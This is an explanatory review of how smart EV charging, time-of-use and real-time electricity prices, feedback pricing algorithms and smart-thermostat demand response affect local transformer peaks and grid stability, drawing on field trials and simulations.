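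Real transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for short periods, so an overload in this trial does not mean a blackout, though frequent overloads wear transformers out sooner. Bailey and colleagues also chose tight limits more often than loose ones, to give the software enough to do, so their figures do not measure how often real transformers would overload. The comparison of maximum loads does not depend on those limits. Another possible weakness is that real neighbours may have more similar habits than the drivers of ten cars from different towns. When Bailey and colleagues grouped similar drivers together, overloads became more frequent under both flat and time-of-use prices, but the difference between the two stayed about the same.

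### Cheap night rates in Britain

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) used charging records from 96 British homes to estimate how large the night peak could become as more homes get electric cars. An aggregator, ev.energy, had scheduled the charging to fit the cheap hours of each home's tariff, typically 11.30 p.m. to 5.30 a.m. Samende and colleagues fed the records into simulated networks of 120 and 205 homes and varied the share of homes with an electric car from 10 to 80 per cent.

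A new peak formed at around 1 a.m. It roughly matched the evening peak when 20 to 30 per cent of homes had an electric car, and exceeded it above 30 per cent. It reached 2.4 times the evening peak in the network with the smallest transformer and 4 times in the other three set-ups. Voltage dips appeared along with the new peak. The cars' location, whether near the transformer, far from it or scattered, made almost no difference.

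The 30 per cent threshold was the same in every set-up, so Samende and colleagues suggest it may apply widely. But the charging data came from the same 96 homes each time. In the larger network, 164 cars are needed for 80 per cent of homes to have one, so the simulation must have reused or scaled up some of the records. The threshold could differ for drivers with other habits or tariffs.

A company already controlled these chargers centrally. Its software minimised the owners' bills, a proxy objective that left out the state of the local network. The supplier had set the tariff. The network company, which would have to replace an overloaded transformer, had no part in setting the charging schedule.

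Meter readings show the same pattern without a simulated network. Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* describes one week in November 2024 at 854 homes, 408 of which had an electric car and a home charger. The homes belonged to the Living Lab, a panel run by the research organisation Energy Systems Catapult. Demand jumped at 12.30 a.m., when the Octopus Go tariff's cheap rate began, and dropped at 5.30 a.m., when it ended. The night peak was twice the evening peak with electric cars at about half of the homes, and about four times the evening peak in groups where every home had one.

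Even these peaks may be well below the maximum. Owners typically charge at home two or three times a week, so Rowland estimates that the sample might show only a third to half of the possible demand. Many more might charge on the same night before a bank holiday weekend, for example. However, only around 3 per cent of British homes had a charger at the time. Samende and colleagues also recruited from the same panel, so the two results are not independent. Neither study has a comparison group without a cheap rate, whose cars might have added to the evening peak instead. Only the Alberta trial tests that possibility.

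### Would market prices spread the charging out?

Most predictions of severe rebound peaks come from simulations. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) argues that nearly all of these simulations leave out an important part of the market, the effect of charging on the wholesale price. The argument concerns real-time pricing, in which the retail price follows the wholesale price hourly or at shorter intervals. Of the 38 simulation studies Hirth reviewed, 34 hold the wholesale price fixed. Every simulated car finds the cheapest hour of the night, and that hour stays the cheapest however many cars use it. In a real market, millions of cars charging in the same hour would raise its price.

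For example, suppose that two night hours cost €40 and €50 per megawatt-hour before any cars charge, and that each gigawatt of charging adds €2 to the price in that hour. Owners need 15 gigawatt-hours in total. If they all assume prices are fixed, they all choose the €40 hour. This raises its price to €70, and many owners would pay less in the other hour. The market is in balance when cars draw 10 gigawatts in the first hour and 5 in the second, because both hours then cost €60.

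Hirth simulated a year of charging by households on one German low-voltage grid, using data for 2025. The grid has 100 homes, of which up to 50 own a car that charges whenever the price is lowest and can also sell power back. The model treats Germany as 190,000 identical grids, so those 50 cars represent 9.5 million. The wholesale price in hour t is

p_t = a × R_t³ + ε_t

where R_t is the national demand left after wind, solar and storage, including the effect of the cars, a is a constant fitted to past prices, and ε_t is the part of the price that demand does not explain. Hirth measures the local peak as the average load in the highest 1 per cent of hours, then adjusts it for the growth in total consumption. With cars that respond to prices at half of the homes, the adjusted peak rises by 260 per cent if wholesale prices are fixed. If they respond to the charging, it rises by only 5 per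 cent.

A transformer has to carry the unadjusted load. The cars raise consumption by 18 per cent, so the 5 per cent increase in the adjusted peak is an increase of about 24 per cent before adjustment. That is still far better than the fixed-price result, in which the unadjusted peak is more than four times its original size.

The finding holds across many battery sizes, charging rules and network charges. The four earlier simulations with price feedback also produced smaller peaks than comparable studies without it, though the peaks did not always disappear. In one, by Lilienkamp and colleagues, charging still added as much as 40 gigawatts in a single hour, and the system had to cut up to 7.8 gigawatts to protect transformers.

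Hirth's result depends on cars being spread fairly evenly across the country. If a quarter as many grids have cars, with the same number of cars in each, the national price responds less and the local peak rises by about three quarters. This matters because early buyers of electric cars tend to live near one another, as Bailey and colleagues point out.

Retailers must also anticipate how their customers will respond to prices. Under real-time pricing, customers usually learn the price a day ahead, and it doesn't change when they plug in. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026), a companion study of home batteries, explains how charging can still affect that price. A retailer that ignores the response buys too little power for the cheap hours and must pay for the shortfall later. It therefore has a reason to bid for more power in those hours, which raises the price in advance. Traders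 who notice the pattern can profit from it, with the same effect on the price. But Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate the response of electric cars.

Even retailers who try could have difficulty. Once charging has evened out the prices, no hour is clearly better for charging, and a tiny difference can send all identical batteries to the same one. The retailers then expect heavy demand in that hour, its price rises, and the batteries all move to another. This resembles the forecast that alternates forever when people react too strongly to it. Hirth notes the danger, but the simulations calculate the balanced outcome directly, so they cannot show whether a market would reach it.

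Hirth lists six empirical studies of charging and local grids, and five found a new peak. Only two tested real-time prices, a Danish study that found a new peak and a Dutch one that did not. Bailey and colleagues expect hourly prices to cause worse local peaks than time-of-use tariffs, because owners would aim for fewer cheap hours. This seems more likely for the next few years, while electric cars are common on some streets but rare nationally. Hirth's case becomes stronger as ownership spreads, provided that retailers learn to predict how owners respond to prices.

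### Why this does not rescue fixed cheap hours

Within a fixed cheap period, the customer pays the same price every hour, whatever happens to the wholesale price, so delaying a car's charging beyond the first minute saves nothing. A British randomised study that Hirth summarises found a peak at the start of the cheap period with home batteries at 708 low-income households. Their tariff was cheapest from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m., and after the batteries arrived, the homes' use of grid power peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent above the old evening peak.

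The company that sets a tariff can change its hours, but it then has to predict how customers will respond. Denmark has more than 740,000 electric cars. *Elbiler presser elnettet* (Stenvei, 2026) reported in November that the Danish network company Trefor El-net would raise its charge for using the grid between midnight and 3 a.m. by more than 360 per cent from 1 January 2027. Cars were charging at almost the same time, and the company feared they would overload local networks. It hopes owners will charge later in the night, but if their apps all look for the cheapest hours, many cars could start together at 3 a.m.

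Trefor's charge is also outside the wholesale market, so the feedback that Hirth describes does not affect it. Five days later, Stenvei (2026) reported in *»Prisen på grisen betyder noget«* that Green Power Denmark, which represents the country's network companies, now considers the present model for household network charges outdated and wants to replace it.

### Delays, staggered hours and local limits

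Britain already requires chargers to stagger their starts. Under regulation 11 of the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charge point must by default wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its power. It must also support delays of up to 30 minutes and allow the maximum delay to be raised or lowered remotely. The owner or another user can override the delay each time. The delay also does not apply if an equivalent random delay has already been applied, or while the charger is providing certain fast demand response services.

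The delay makes national demand rise more gradually but does little to reduce the load on a transformer. In the ten-car example, every car starts by 12:10 a.m. and none finishes before 2 a.m., so all ten charge at the same time for 110 minutes. Even with the half-hour delay, they would all charge at the same time for 90 minutes.

| Arrangement in the ten-car example | Most cars charging at once | Highest load (rating 40 kW) |
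|---|---|---|
| Flat price, owners plug in on arrival | 3 | 36 kW |
| Cheap rate from midnight | 10 | 75 kW |
| Cheap rate with a random delay of up to 10 minutes | 10 | 75 kW |
| Start times of midnight, 2 a.m. and 4 a.m., shared out evenly | 4 | 33 kW |
| All cars slowed to fill the six cheap hours | 10 | 28 kW |

The Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* says that another solution will be needed as charging demand grows. The UK government nevertheless plans to keep the random delay, and the consultation draft of its *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would also apply one to electric heating and home batteries. BEAMA, an association of equipment manufacturers, wants the government to keep the delays for car charging to a minimum.

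Staggered tariffs give different homes different cheap hours. Rowland favours this approach, and in the table it works well because the start times are evenly shared among ten neighbours. If a supplier assigned them at random, then on a night when all ten cars charged, there would be a 23 per cent chance that six or more had the same start time and overloaded the transformer. Random assignment evens out demand across a country, but not reliably on a single street. A supplier could avoid these overloads if it knew which homes shared a transformer and coordinated with other suppliers, since neighbours often buy from different companies.

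Local capacity limits deal with the transformer more directly. Australia uses dynamic operating envelopes, in which the network company sends chargers the capacity currently available. Samende and colleagues propose a version for aggregators. The network company would regularly allocate each aggregator a capacity, based on its past demand and current network conditions, and encourage it to stay between 40 and 70 per cent of that allocation. The aggregator would earn a fixed payment for each kilowatt-hour used below its allocation and a bonus for spreading demand more evenly. It could lose part of the payment if it exceeded the allocation.

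This would give the aggregator a reason to have its software account for the network as well as its customers' bills. But Samende and colleagues leave real-time operation to future work, so there is no good evidence yet of how aggregators would respond. Because allocations would depend on past demand, an aggregator might also get a larger one by letting demand run high beforehand, much as the paper mills in Maine raised their baselines.

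### How many owners accept management

Central management performed best in Alberta, and owners seemed content with it, overriding only 44 of 5,743 managed charging sessions. Twenty cars left the managed group, compared with nine in the time-of-use group, but nine of the twenty left after a software problem forced their owners to reset passwords. When Bailey and colleagues later offered managed charging to the control group, 34 of the 35 owners who replied accepted.

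These people had all answered advertisements for a study of smart charging. In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) instead studied 12,174 households in San Mateo County, California. The sample included nearly all the single-family homes without solar panels where the local supplier, Peninsula Clean Energy, knew there was an electric car. Some households received an email offering a randomly chosen monthly payment if they let an app manage their charging.

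With no payment, 1.0 per cent enrolled in managed charging. Enrolment was just over 2 per cent at $5 a month, just over 4 per cent at $20, and only 4.6 per cent at $40, which is around 15 per cent of a typical electricity bill. About a fifth of those who enrolled never let the app manage a charging session but still received the payment. Offering managed charging had no meaningful effect on the average household's electricity use at any hour of the day.

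If 4.6 per cent of owners accept managed charging and neighbours decide independently, about 62 per cent of transformers serving ten cars would have no managed car. In the example with a midnight start, five of the ten owners would have to accept management to bring the load down to 40 kilowatts. The payment needed to recruit half the owners is unknown, because even the highest offer recruited far fewer.

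The Alberta and California results are compatible, because management works well for volunteers but few owners volunteer. Burlig and colleagues suspect that many dislike sharing their car's data. Only around 2 per cent of owners offered monitoring without management enrolled, though this was about twice the rate among those offered unpaid management. San Mateo is a wealthy county, where $40 may matter less than elsewhere, but Burlig and colleagues cite similarly low enrolment in a very different setting.

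Participation may also depend on what customers are offered. Peninsula Clean Energy's customers already had time-of-use tariffs, so they could charge cheaply at night without handing over control. Some British suppliers instead offer discounted charging to customers who let the supplier choose the hours. This may attract more people, but these suppliers generally schedule charging for when wholesale prices are low, so local transformers could still overload.

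### When one company controls many chargers

Managing charging on a large scale creates a risk that many chargers will switch on at once. A neighbourhood transformer can usually tolerate a short overload, but the national grid must stay in balance at all times. *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study by the engineering company Sygensys for NESO's predecessor, National Grid ESO, estimated the effect of such a surge. It assumed that Britain would have 12 to 26 million electric cars by 2035, typically with 7-kilowatt chargers. If 2 per cent started charging at once, demand would rise by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts. Sygensys considered this significantly more severe than the sudden loss of generation in August 2019, which interrupted supply to more than a million customers.

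A single large aggregator could plausibly control two per cent of 12 million cars, or 240,000. A programming error, a wrongly published price or an attack might make its software start charging them all at once. Poorly coordinated control systems could also make a group of chargers switch on and off repeatedly. A random delay of up to ten minutes would turn the largest of these steps into a rise of about 360 megawatts a minute. Sygensys warned that even with the delay, price-driven charging could cause rapid changes of several gigawatts. A remote command can also shorten the delay, so an attacker might be able to remove that protection first.

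The follow-up study, National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), treats the failure of an aggregator's computer system as a "digital contingency", comparable to the loss of a power station. Sygensys suggested that Britain's security standards, which set out the faults the grid must survive, should account for such failures. It also advised regulators to avoid fixed time periods in the rules for chargers, and said half-hourly prices were too coarse to produce smooth changes in demand. The government has since proposed licences for companies that control household demand.

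Letting owners override a charger helps those who need their cars urgently, but it can add to the problem, because many people might press the button within minutes of one another after a power cut or before a storm. Sygensys identified these dangers in workshops with network companies and research organisations, then simulated some of them. It found that engineers consider a sudden mass response possible, but did not estimate how likely it is. Sygensys also put the potential savings from smart charging at around £400 million a year by 2030, so Britain has good reason to make the software safer rather than give up on managed charging.

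## Setting electricity prices when the customers' response is uncertain

A utility whose customers will not let it control their equipment can instead vary the price they pay for electricity. To set that price, it needs to know how much demand will change in response, but it rarely does. If the increase is too small, a cable stays overloaded, while an unnecessarily large one leads people to turn down their heating with no benefit to the grid.

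### Five-minute prices on Bornholm

From October 2014 to May 2015, a research project called EcoGrid EU ran a market on the Danish island of Bornholm that sent homes a new electricity price every five minutes. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the project planned to recruit at least 2,600 of the island's 28,000 electricity customers. About 1,900 households took part, along with 100 industrial customers. *Demand response in a market environment* (Larsen, 2016), a doctoral thesis by the engineer who developed the forecasting and market software, describes how the trial worked.

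Each home had a smart meter, and about half had automatic controllers that responded to the price, mostly by adjusting heat pumps or electric radiators. A statistical model predicted the homes' total demand from the time of day, the weather, and past, present and forecast prices. It also estimated how demand would respond to a price change, and in one version the response peaked after 15 minutes and then faded. When wind power differed from its forecast, the market software calculated the cheapest mix of changes in generation and household demand. It then used the statistical model in reverse to find the price that should produce the desired change in demand. Meter readings were used to update the next forecast.

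When the meter data were stable, the forecasts for the next five minutes were good. Their average error was 1.6 per cent, against 2 per cent for assuming that demand would stay the same. In tests on past data, also from stable periods, including the price terms reduced the error from 1.4 to 1.1 per cent. But the meters reported over the mobile phone network, and the number reporting could rise from 250 in one five-minute period to 1,700 in the next. The software scaled each batch up to all 1,900 homes, so the readings jumped by 7 per cent on average and by as much as 25 per cent. These jumps caused large errors in forecasts for longer periods.

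Demand fell after 80 per cent of the market's largest requests for a cut and rose after all of its largest requests for an increase. Larsen estimated the maximum size of the response at 680 kilowatts, or 21.6 per cent of peak demand. Almost all of it came from automatic equipment. The 455 households that had to react by hand changed their demand by at most 4 kilowatts, about 0.5 per cent of their peak. They had little reason to try, because the project guaranteed that nobody would pay more than they would outside the trial, and the five-minute prices did not affect their bills. Even for homes with automated heat pumps, the saving at those prices was only about €2 a year, while the equipment cost more than €350.

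Some of the errors had nothing to do with prices. Demand spiked every Monday at 6 a.m., and the model failed to predict it each time. A manufacturer explained that all its water heaters ran a cleaning cycle then. Some participants who wanted a warmer house put the thermometer in the fridge instead of changing the thermostat, which corrupted the temperature data. One group of 84 homes with heat pumps showed no response to prices at all. After the analysis revealed this, the developers changed the software, and the homes began to respond.

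The project also tried to use prices to protect a local cable. For two months in 2015, 28 homes received separate prices meant to keep their combined demand below a limit. Demand exceeded the limit every day. When these homes were charged more than everyone else, their demand fell below the model's prediction for the ordinary price only 51 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Larsen mainly blames the meter readings, which arrived 30 minutes late, so an overload could develop before the software reacted. The small number of homes also made their demand hard to predict.

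### How real-time prices can become unstable

Late information can also destabilise a whole market. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analysed an operator that knows what generators charge but not how much customers value electricity. It assumes that demand in the next five minutes will equal demand in the last five. It sets the price at the marginal cost of meeting that demand, which is the cost of generating one more unit. Customers respond to the price, and the operator uses their new demand to set the next one:

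p_{t+1} = c′(D(p_t))

Here p_t is the price in period t, D(p) is what customers use at price p, and c′ is the marginal cost of supplying that amount. A high price reduces demand, the low demand leads to a low price, and demand then rises again. Economists call this the cobweb effect and first described it in crop markets, where growers who plant according to last season's price alternate between producing too much and too little.

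Whether the swings die out depends on elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in price. Write e_D for the elasticity of demand and e_S for that of supply. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if

θ* = max over p of |e_D(p)| / |e_S(p)| < 1

In words, customers must respond proportionally less than generators do at every price. Suppose the market would balance at €50 but the price starts at €55, and both elasticities are constant. If customers respond half as strongly as generators, the next prices are about €47.70, €51.20, €49.40 and €50.30. If customers respond 1.2 times as strongly, the next prices are about €44.60, €57.40, €42.40 and €60.90, and the swings keep growing.

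Roozbehani and colleagues show that a market can fail this test and still be stable. Their example has a ratio of 2, and they prove its stability using a more general measure of elasticity. Passing the test doesn't rule out high volatility, because random changes in demand keep disturbing the market. The upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ*), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5.

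Volatility depends heavily on the share of customers who face real-time prices. In one simulated day, over 90 per cent of demand responded to the price, and volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time retail prices. In another, about 30 per cent responded, and it was 2.3 times as high, although the two simulations also used different cost curves. A small trial is therefore unlikely to reveal the problem. Forecasting from several past periods instead of one helps only partly. In the simulations, it calmed small disturbances for ratios up to about 3, but it calmed large ones only when the ratio was very close to 1.

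The model leaves out limits on power lines and generators, and its customers react fully within five minutes. Slower reactions would make the market less volatile, but the model also omits the way real customers postpone their use, as when a heat pump that switches off now has to run later. Larsen and colleagues simulated a market that did not account for this and found cobweb swings. Scaled up to all of Denmark's heat pumps, these swings could raise demand by 100 megawatts and lower it by as much 15 minutes later. They remedied this by including the later effects of each price in the market's calculation. Consumption on Bornholm was 66 per cent more volatile than in the simulation, but faulty meters and interruptions to the trial make the results hard to compare.

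Hirth expects wholesale price feedback to spread out car charging, but that feedback could cause the same swings if the price always followed the last period's demand.

### Correcting the price by measuring power

A utility that can measure the effect of a price and then adjust it does not have to predict customers' response exactly. Cavraro, Bernstein and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Demand Response Under Stochastic, Price-Dependent User Behavior*, propose an algorithm that adjusts prices this way while a local network is overloaded. They argue that households' sensitivity to price is very hard to estimate because households respond only slightly, and their responses depend on income, family size and many other factors.

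In their model, the network has many nodes, each serving a neighbourhood. During an event, the utility adds an amount x to the ordinary price at a node. Some demand, such as that of refrigerators, stays the same. The flexible part, w, is random, and its distribution depends on x. Its average is

E[w] = δ − βx

where δ is the flexible demand before the event and β is the fall in demand for each unit added to the price. The utility does not know β, so it uses an estimate, β̂. If it has no estimate, it can set β̂ to 1 at every node, which assumes little more than that higher prices reduce demand. It then repeats four steps:

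1. Calculate a new x from the previous one, β̂ and a multiplier λ.
2. Send the new price to customers.
3. Measure the total power P.
4. Raise λ if P is above the target P_ref, and lower it if P is below.

The multiplier acts as a running penalty for missing the target, and the longer the overload lasts, the higher it pushes the price. For a single node, the two updates are

x ← x − ε[(2β̂ + κ)x + β̂(π − π₀) − d − λβ̂]

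λ ← (1 − εη)λ + ε(P − P_ref)

Here ε is the step size, π is the ordinary retail price, π₀ is the utility's cost of energy and d is the node's demand before the event. The weight κ keeps the price close to its ordinary level, and η is a small damping term. If an update takes x or λ outside its fixed limits, the algorithm brings it back inside.

Cavraro and colleagues write the factor on λ as (1 + εη) in their algorithm but as (1 − εη) in the methods they compare it with. The minus sign is correct. The update comes from the Lagrangian, a function that combines the cost with the penalty and here contains λ(P − P_ref) − (η/2)λ². Its slope with respect to λ is P − P_ref − ηλ, and adding ε times this slope to λ gives the factor (1 − εη). With a plus sign, λ would keep rising even when power was exactly on target.

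### A planned price that delivers half the cut

Suppose the utility wants to cut demand at one node by 30 kilowatts. It believes that β is 1, so it adds 30 units to the price. But β is really 0.5, so demand falls by only 15 kilowatts, and a utility working in open loop would never detect the shortfall.

A simplified version of the algorithm shows how measurement corrects the error. It omits the terms for the utility's costs and revenue, sets ε, κ and β̂ to 1 and η to 0, and starts λ at 30. The price increase then equals the latest λ. The first measured cut is 15 kilowatts too small, so the next increase is 45, which produces a cut of 22.5 kilowatts. The next two increases are 52.5 and 56.25, which produce cuts of about 26.3 and 28.1 kilowatts. The increases approach 60, which produces the full 30-kilowatt cut, even though the utility's estimate of β stays at 1.

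With η at 0.01, the value Cavraro and colleagues used, the increase settles at 58.8 and the cut at 29.4 kilowatts. Whatever the value of β̂, λ stops changing only when the remaining overload equals ηλ, so a poor estimate need not prevent the utility from nearly reaching its target.

However, the process has to settle on a price. If β is really 2.2, the first increase of 30 cuts demand by 66 kilowatts, assuming that customers can cut that much. The correction then returns the price to its ordinary level, demand recovers, and the increase keeps alternating between 30 and 0. With half the step size, the increases are 30, 12 and then 13.8, which is close to the 13.6 that the utility needs. The utility therefore does not need an accurate β, but it does need a rough upper limit on β to choose a safe step size.

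Late readings cause a similar problem. In the earlier case where β is 0.5, a utility that changes the price every five minutes but receives readings 30 minutes late, as on Bornholm, would keep adding 15 to the price. The price would reach 135 before the effect of the first correction appeared in the data. It would then swing more and more widely until it reached its limits. Smaller steps would prevent this, but the utility would respond more slowly to the overload.

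Cavraro and colleagues prove more generally that, for small enough steps, an upper bound on the algorithm's expected error shrinks by a constant factor each round, down to a minimum. That minimum is higher when β̂ is further from β, when individual power readings are noisier, or when the best price moves quickly because other demand is changing.

### Four methods on a simulated network

Cavraro and colleagues tested the feedback algorithm on a simulated version of a standard feeder, a local network with 37 connection points, 25 of which had customers. They drew each node's β at random between 0 and 2 and set every β̂ to 1. They ran the algorithm 300 times with random customer responses and compared it with three methods that calculate prices without measuring power.

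| Method | Information it uses | Other demand constant | Other demand changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative optimum | True β | Close to target, near-optimal prices | Close to target, at the lowest cost of the methods that achieved this |
| Performatively stable price | True β, but ignores the effect of price on demand when choosing the price | Missed target, low cost | Missed target, lowest cost |
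| Optimum with estimated β | β̂ = 1 | Missed target, low cost | Cut more than necessary, highest cost |
| Feedback algorithm | β̂ = 1 and measured power | Close to target, near-optimal prices | Close to target, slightly above the optimum's cost |

The test with changing demand used minute-by-minute records from real homes, with 25 homes at each node, for an event from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. The low costs in the table exclude any damage from the overload, so they are not evidence of success.

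The performatively stable price failed because the method treats demand as fixed while choosing the price, which better data would not change. The calculation therefore shows no benefit to the network from raising the price, and λ drops out of the price update. At a single node, the price increase settles at d/(κ + β) regardless of the power target.

In further tests with different values of β̂, worse estimates moved the feedback algorithm's prices further from the best ones, but the algorithm still met the power target. This is good evidence that measurement can compensate for a wrong β, but much weaker evidence that the method would work with real households. The simulated customers follow the linear average response that the algorithm assumes, which is plausible only for small price changes. They respond to a price as strongly in the fifth hour as in the first, do not catch up later on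 the electricity use they postponed, and never try to game the system. The simulated utility also receives each power reading in time for the next update, which did not happen in the most similar field trial, with the 28 homes on Bornholm.

### Whose costs count

Even if the algorithm worked perfectly with real households, it would be pursuing a questionable objective. During an event, it minimises the average value of

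π₀P − customers' payments + (κ/2)x²

while trying to keep power within the target. A higher payment from customers therefore counts as a gain. The last term discourages large price changes, but nothing in the objective represents comfort or health. A kilowatt from postponed laundry counts the same as a kilowatt from a heater in a sick person's bedroom.

The effect is clearest for people who cannot respond. A node might use 10 kilowatts and have a β of practically zero, perhaps because its residents have already turned off everything they can spare. With the simulation's κ of 5 and ordinary price of 2, a utility that knew β exactly would still add 10/5 = 2 to the price, doubling it. Demand would not fall, and the utility would collect more money. The size of the increase depends on κ and the units, but the utility would have an incentive to raise the price whatever their values.

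Roozbehani and colleagues use a different measure, social welfare, which is the value customers get from electricity minus the cost of producing it. Customers' payments to suppliers cancel out, which would remove the reason to charge people who cannot respond. But social welfare still measures value by willingness to pay, so a household that turns off its heating because it cannot afford the price would appear to place little value on warmth.

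A utility could add an estimate of customers' losses to the objective. Cavraro and colleagues note that customers respond linearly when their benefit from electricity is a quadratic function of their use, and the lost benefit can be calculated from such a function. But the calculation needs β, and measurements of total power do not show how much each household has given up, so feedback from them can correct a wrong forecast of demand but not a wrong estimate of customers' losses.

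### What price caps can and cannot do

The algorithm keeps the price x between a minimum and a maximum, which Cavraro and colleagues describe as protecting customers from excessive swings in their bills. The maximum limits how much a utility can charge customers who cannot respond to the price, and it stops an unstable price from rising indefinitely. But the utility still gains from charging more below that maximum.

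A cap can also make the power target impossible to meet. In the worked example, with β at 0.5, a cap of 40 would limit the cut to 20 kilowatts and leave a 10-kilowatt overload, which the utility would have to remove another way. λ would keep rising by 10 a round. If λ had reached 100 when the necessary cut fell to 5 kilowatts, the simplified algorithm would keep the price at the cap for four more rounds, because λ would first have to fall below 40. Engineers can prevent this by stopping λ from rising while the price is at its cap.

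A price cap also does not guarantee an affordable bill or a warm home. EcoGrid EU protected both more directly, with its guarantee on bills and with controllers that kept indoor temperature within a default range of 3°C. Larsen suspects that the guarantee was one reason households without automatic equipment barely responded. A utility could instead pay vulnerable customers a fixed credit, which would help with their bills without changing the price of each extra kilowatt-hour. But it would first have to identify those customers, and the credit would not ensure that they kept the heating on.

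Larsen concluded that direct control, or high prices on a few critical occasions, might be more reliable for the grid than continuous pricing. Bornholm's next project, EcoGrid 2.0, used direct load control, in which a utility or its contractor adjusts a customer's equipment remotely. Jensen (2018) reported in *EcoGrid 2.0 ready to reveal partial results* that the project reused the earlier equipment to control 1,000 heat pumps and electric radiators. The project's final report describes how aggregators pooled the flexible demand of 800 homes and summer houses and managed it to meet market needs.

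## Thermostats that a utility can adjust

Direct load control suits air conditioning and electric heating because a house changes temperature slowly after the equipment stops. The utility no longer has to predict how customers will respond to a price, but it still needs a behaviour model because most programmes let residents cancel an adjustment. The model predicts how many will cancel, mainly from their past thermostat use.

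### From enrolment to recovery

Older programmes use a switch on the air conditioner to stop its compressor for part of each hour. *Residential HVAC Demand Response* (Sparn, 2024) describes the move from these switches to smart thermostats, which let the utility change the setpoint (the target temperature). Customers enrol by linking their thermostats to the programme, usually in return for a bill credit.

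Suppose a thermostat has a setpoint of 74°F on a hot day. Before the event, the utility may pre-cool the house by lowering the setpoint to 72°F for an hour or two. At 4 p.m. the utility raises the setpoint to 78°F. The air conditioner stays off while the house warms up, then runs just enough to hold 78°F. A resident who feels too hot can override the change by turning the thermostat back down, though Google warns customers in British Columbia that they may lose their reward if they do. At 7 p.m. the setpoint returns to 74°F.

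Demand can surge when the event ends and the thermostats return to their normal settings. If 10,000 homes have 3-kilowatt air conditioners that each run half the time, they normally draw about 15 megawatts, because they switch on and off at different moments. After the event, every house is too warm, so all the air conditioners run at once and draw 30 megawatts. This is the same kind of rebound peak that electric cars can cause. The operator can reduce it by ending the event at different times for different groups of homes.

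An event also saves little energy overall. *Human-in-the-Loop Simulation for Real-Time Exploration of HVAC Demand Flexibility* (2025) simulated raising a building's setpoint by 1°C from noon to 2 p.m. Power use fell sharply and then rose briefly above normal. Over the whole day, consumption was only about 1 per cent lower.

### Savings that residents undid

Engineering models predict that smart thermostats save energy even without a utility's commands, because residents can schedule less heating and cooling for when they are asleep or out. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction on 1,385 California households that had volunteered for the study. A random half were offered a free thermostat with professional installation, and the study tracked both groups' meter readings for 18 months. Thermostats were installed in 73 per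 cent of the homes that received the offer, and the estimates adjust for the offered homes that did not get one.

The engineering predictions for these homes were savings of 1.3 per cent on electricity and 4.0 per cent on gas. In the experiment, electricity use fell by 0.09 per cent and gas use rose by 1.7 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for gas runs from a saving of about 2 per cent to an increase of about 6 per cent, so the result rejects the predicted saving. The interval for electricity runs from a saving of 3.9 per cent to an increase of 3.7 per cent, so the predicted saving remains possible. Brandon and colleagues write that one version of their electricity estimate rejects the prediction, but the standard errors they print are too large to support that claim.

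Records from 372 of the thermostats suggest that the savings did not appear because residents overrode the efficient schedules they had programmed. The schedules' setpoints averaged 79°F for cooling and 64°F for heating. Residents overrode them an average of 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house cooler in summer or warmer in winter. Households that used the schedules as engineers assume they will saved 8 to 19 per cent of their gas, but no electricity. Brandon and colleagues caution against treating this comparison as causal, because residents chose their own schedules.

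Overrides may be only part of the explanation. The engineering models also assume that people with an ordinary thermostat leave it at one temperature. If people in the control group turned theirs down at bedtime, a smart thermostat had less energy left to save. The ordinary thermostats kept no records, so the experiment cannot show how often this happened.

Results for peak periods were mixed. On 18 days when the utility, PG&E, asked customers to save power, homes with smart thermostats used 4.2 per cent less electricity than the control group between 2 and 7 p.m. Alerts from the state's grid operator had no significant effect.

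### When software makes the change

In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied 2,133 Ontario homes with ecobee thermostats. Most households in the province pay time-of-use prices. In August 2019 ecobee, the manufacturer, invited 1,319 of the homes, chosen at random, to turn on a feature that automatically pre-cools the house and then raises the setpoint by 1 to 4 degrees when electricity is expensive. Customers choose how strongly the feature acts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

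The feature cut the running time of air conditioners between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. by about 44 minutes, or 88 per cent. Average discomfort, measured as the gap between the indoor temperature and the one the customer had programmed, rose by only 0.20 to 0.25 degrees. Most of the increase was in the third of homes where people were usually in during the day. Overrides cancelled that day's savings, but they were infrequent, and few customers turned the feature off.

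These results are compatible with the Californian ones. Brandon and colleagues measured a household's total energy use when residents managed the thermostat themselves, while Blonz and colleagues measured air conditioning during a few expensive hours under automatic control. The Ontario customers had also owned their thermostats for at least a year and agreed to share their data, so they may have been unusually comfortable with the technology.

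Automation does not always lower peak demand. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) reports a pilot of a new controller for heat pumps and electric water heaters. On winter days, the controller reduced peaks by an average of 2 to 5 kilowatts compared with ripple control, an older system that switches equipment by signals sent along the power lines. But the peaks were no lower than with no control, so the benefit may have come mostly from removing a problem that ripple control had created. No participants reported unwanted temperature changes.

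Larger programmes provide evidence on overrides, though much of it comes from companies that sell the service. ecobee (2026) announced that an independent evaluation had found 108 megawatts of savings from its thermostats in summer 2025. In the same release, the company reported 11 events and more than 143,000 enrolled thermostats, whose owners could opt out at any time. ecobee also reports that participation averaged about 73 per cent in a separate emergency programme in Texas that summer. Bourg, Godinez and colleagues found that savings per home in two California demonstrations generally matched those in utilities' own evaluations, but they had reservations about reliability because of rejected signals, opt-outs and interviews with participants.

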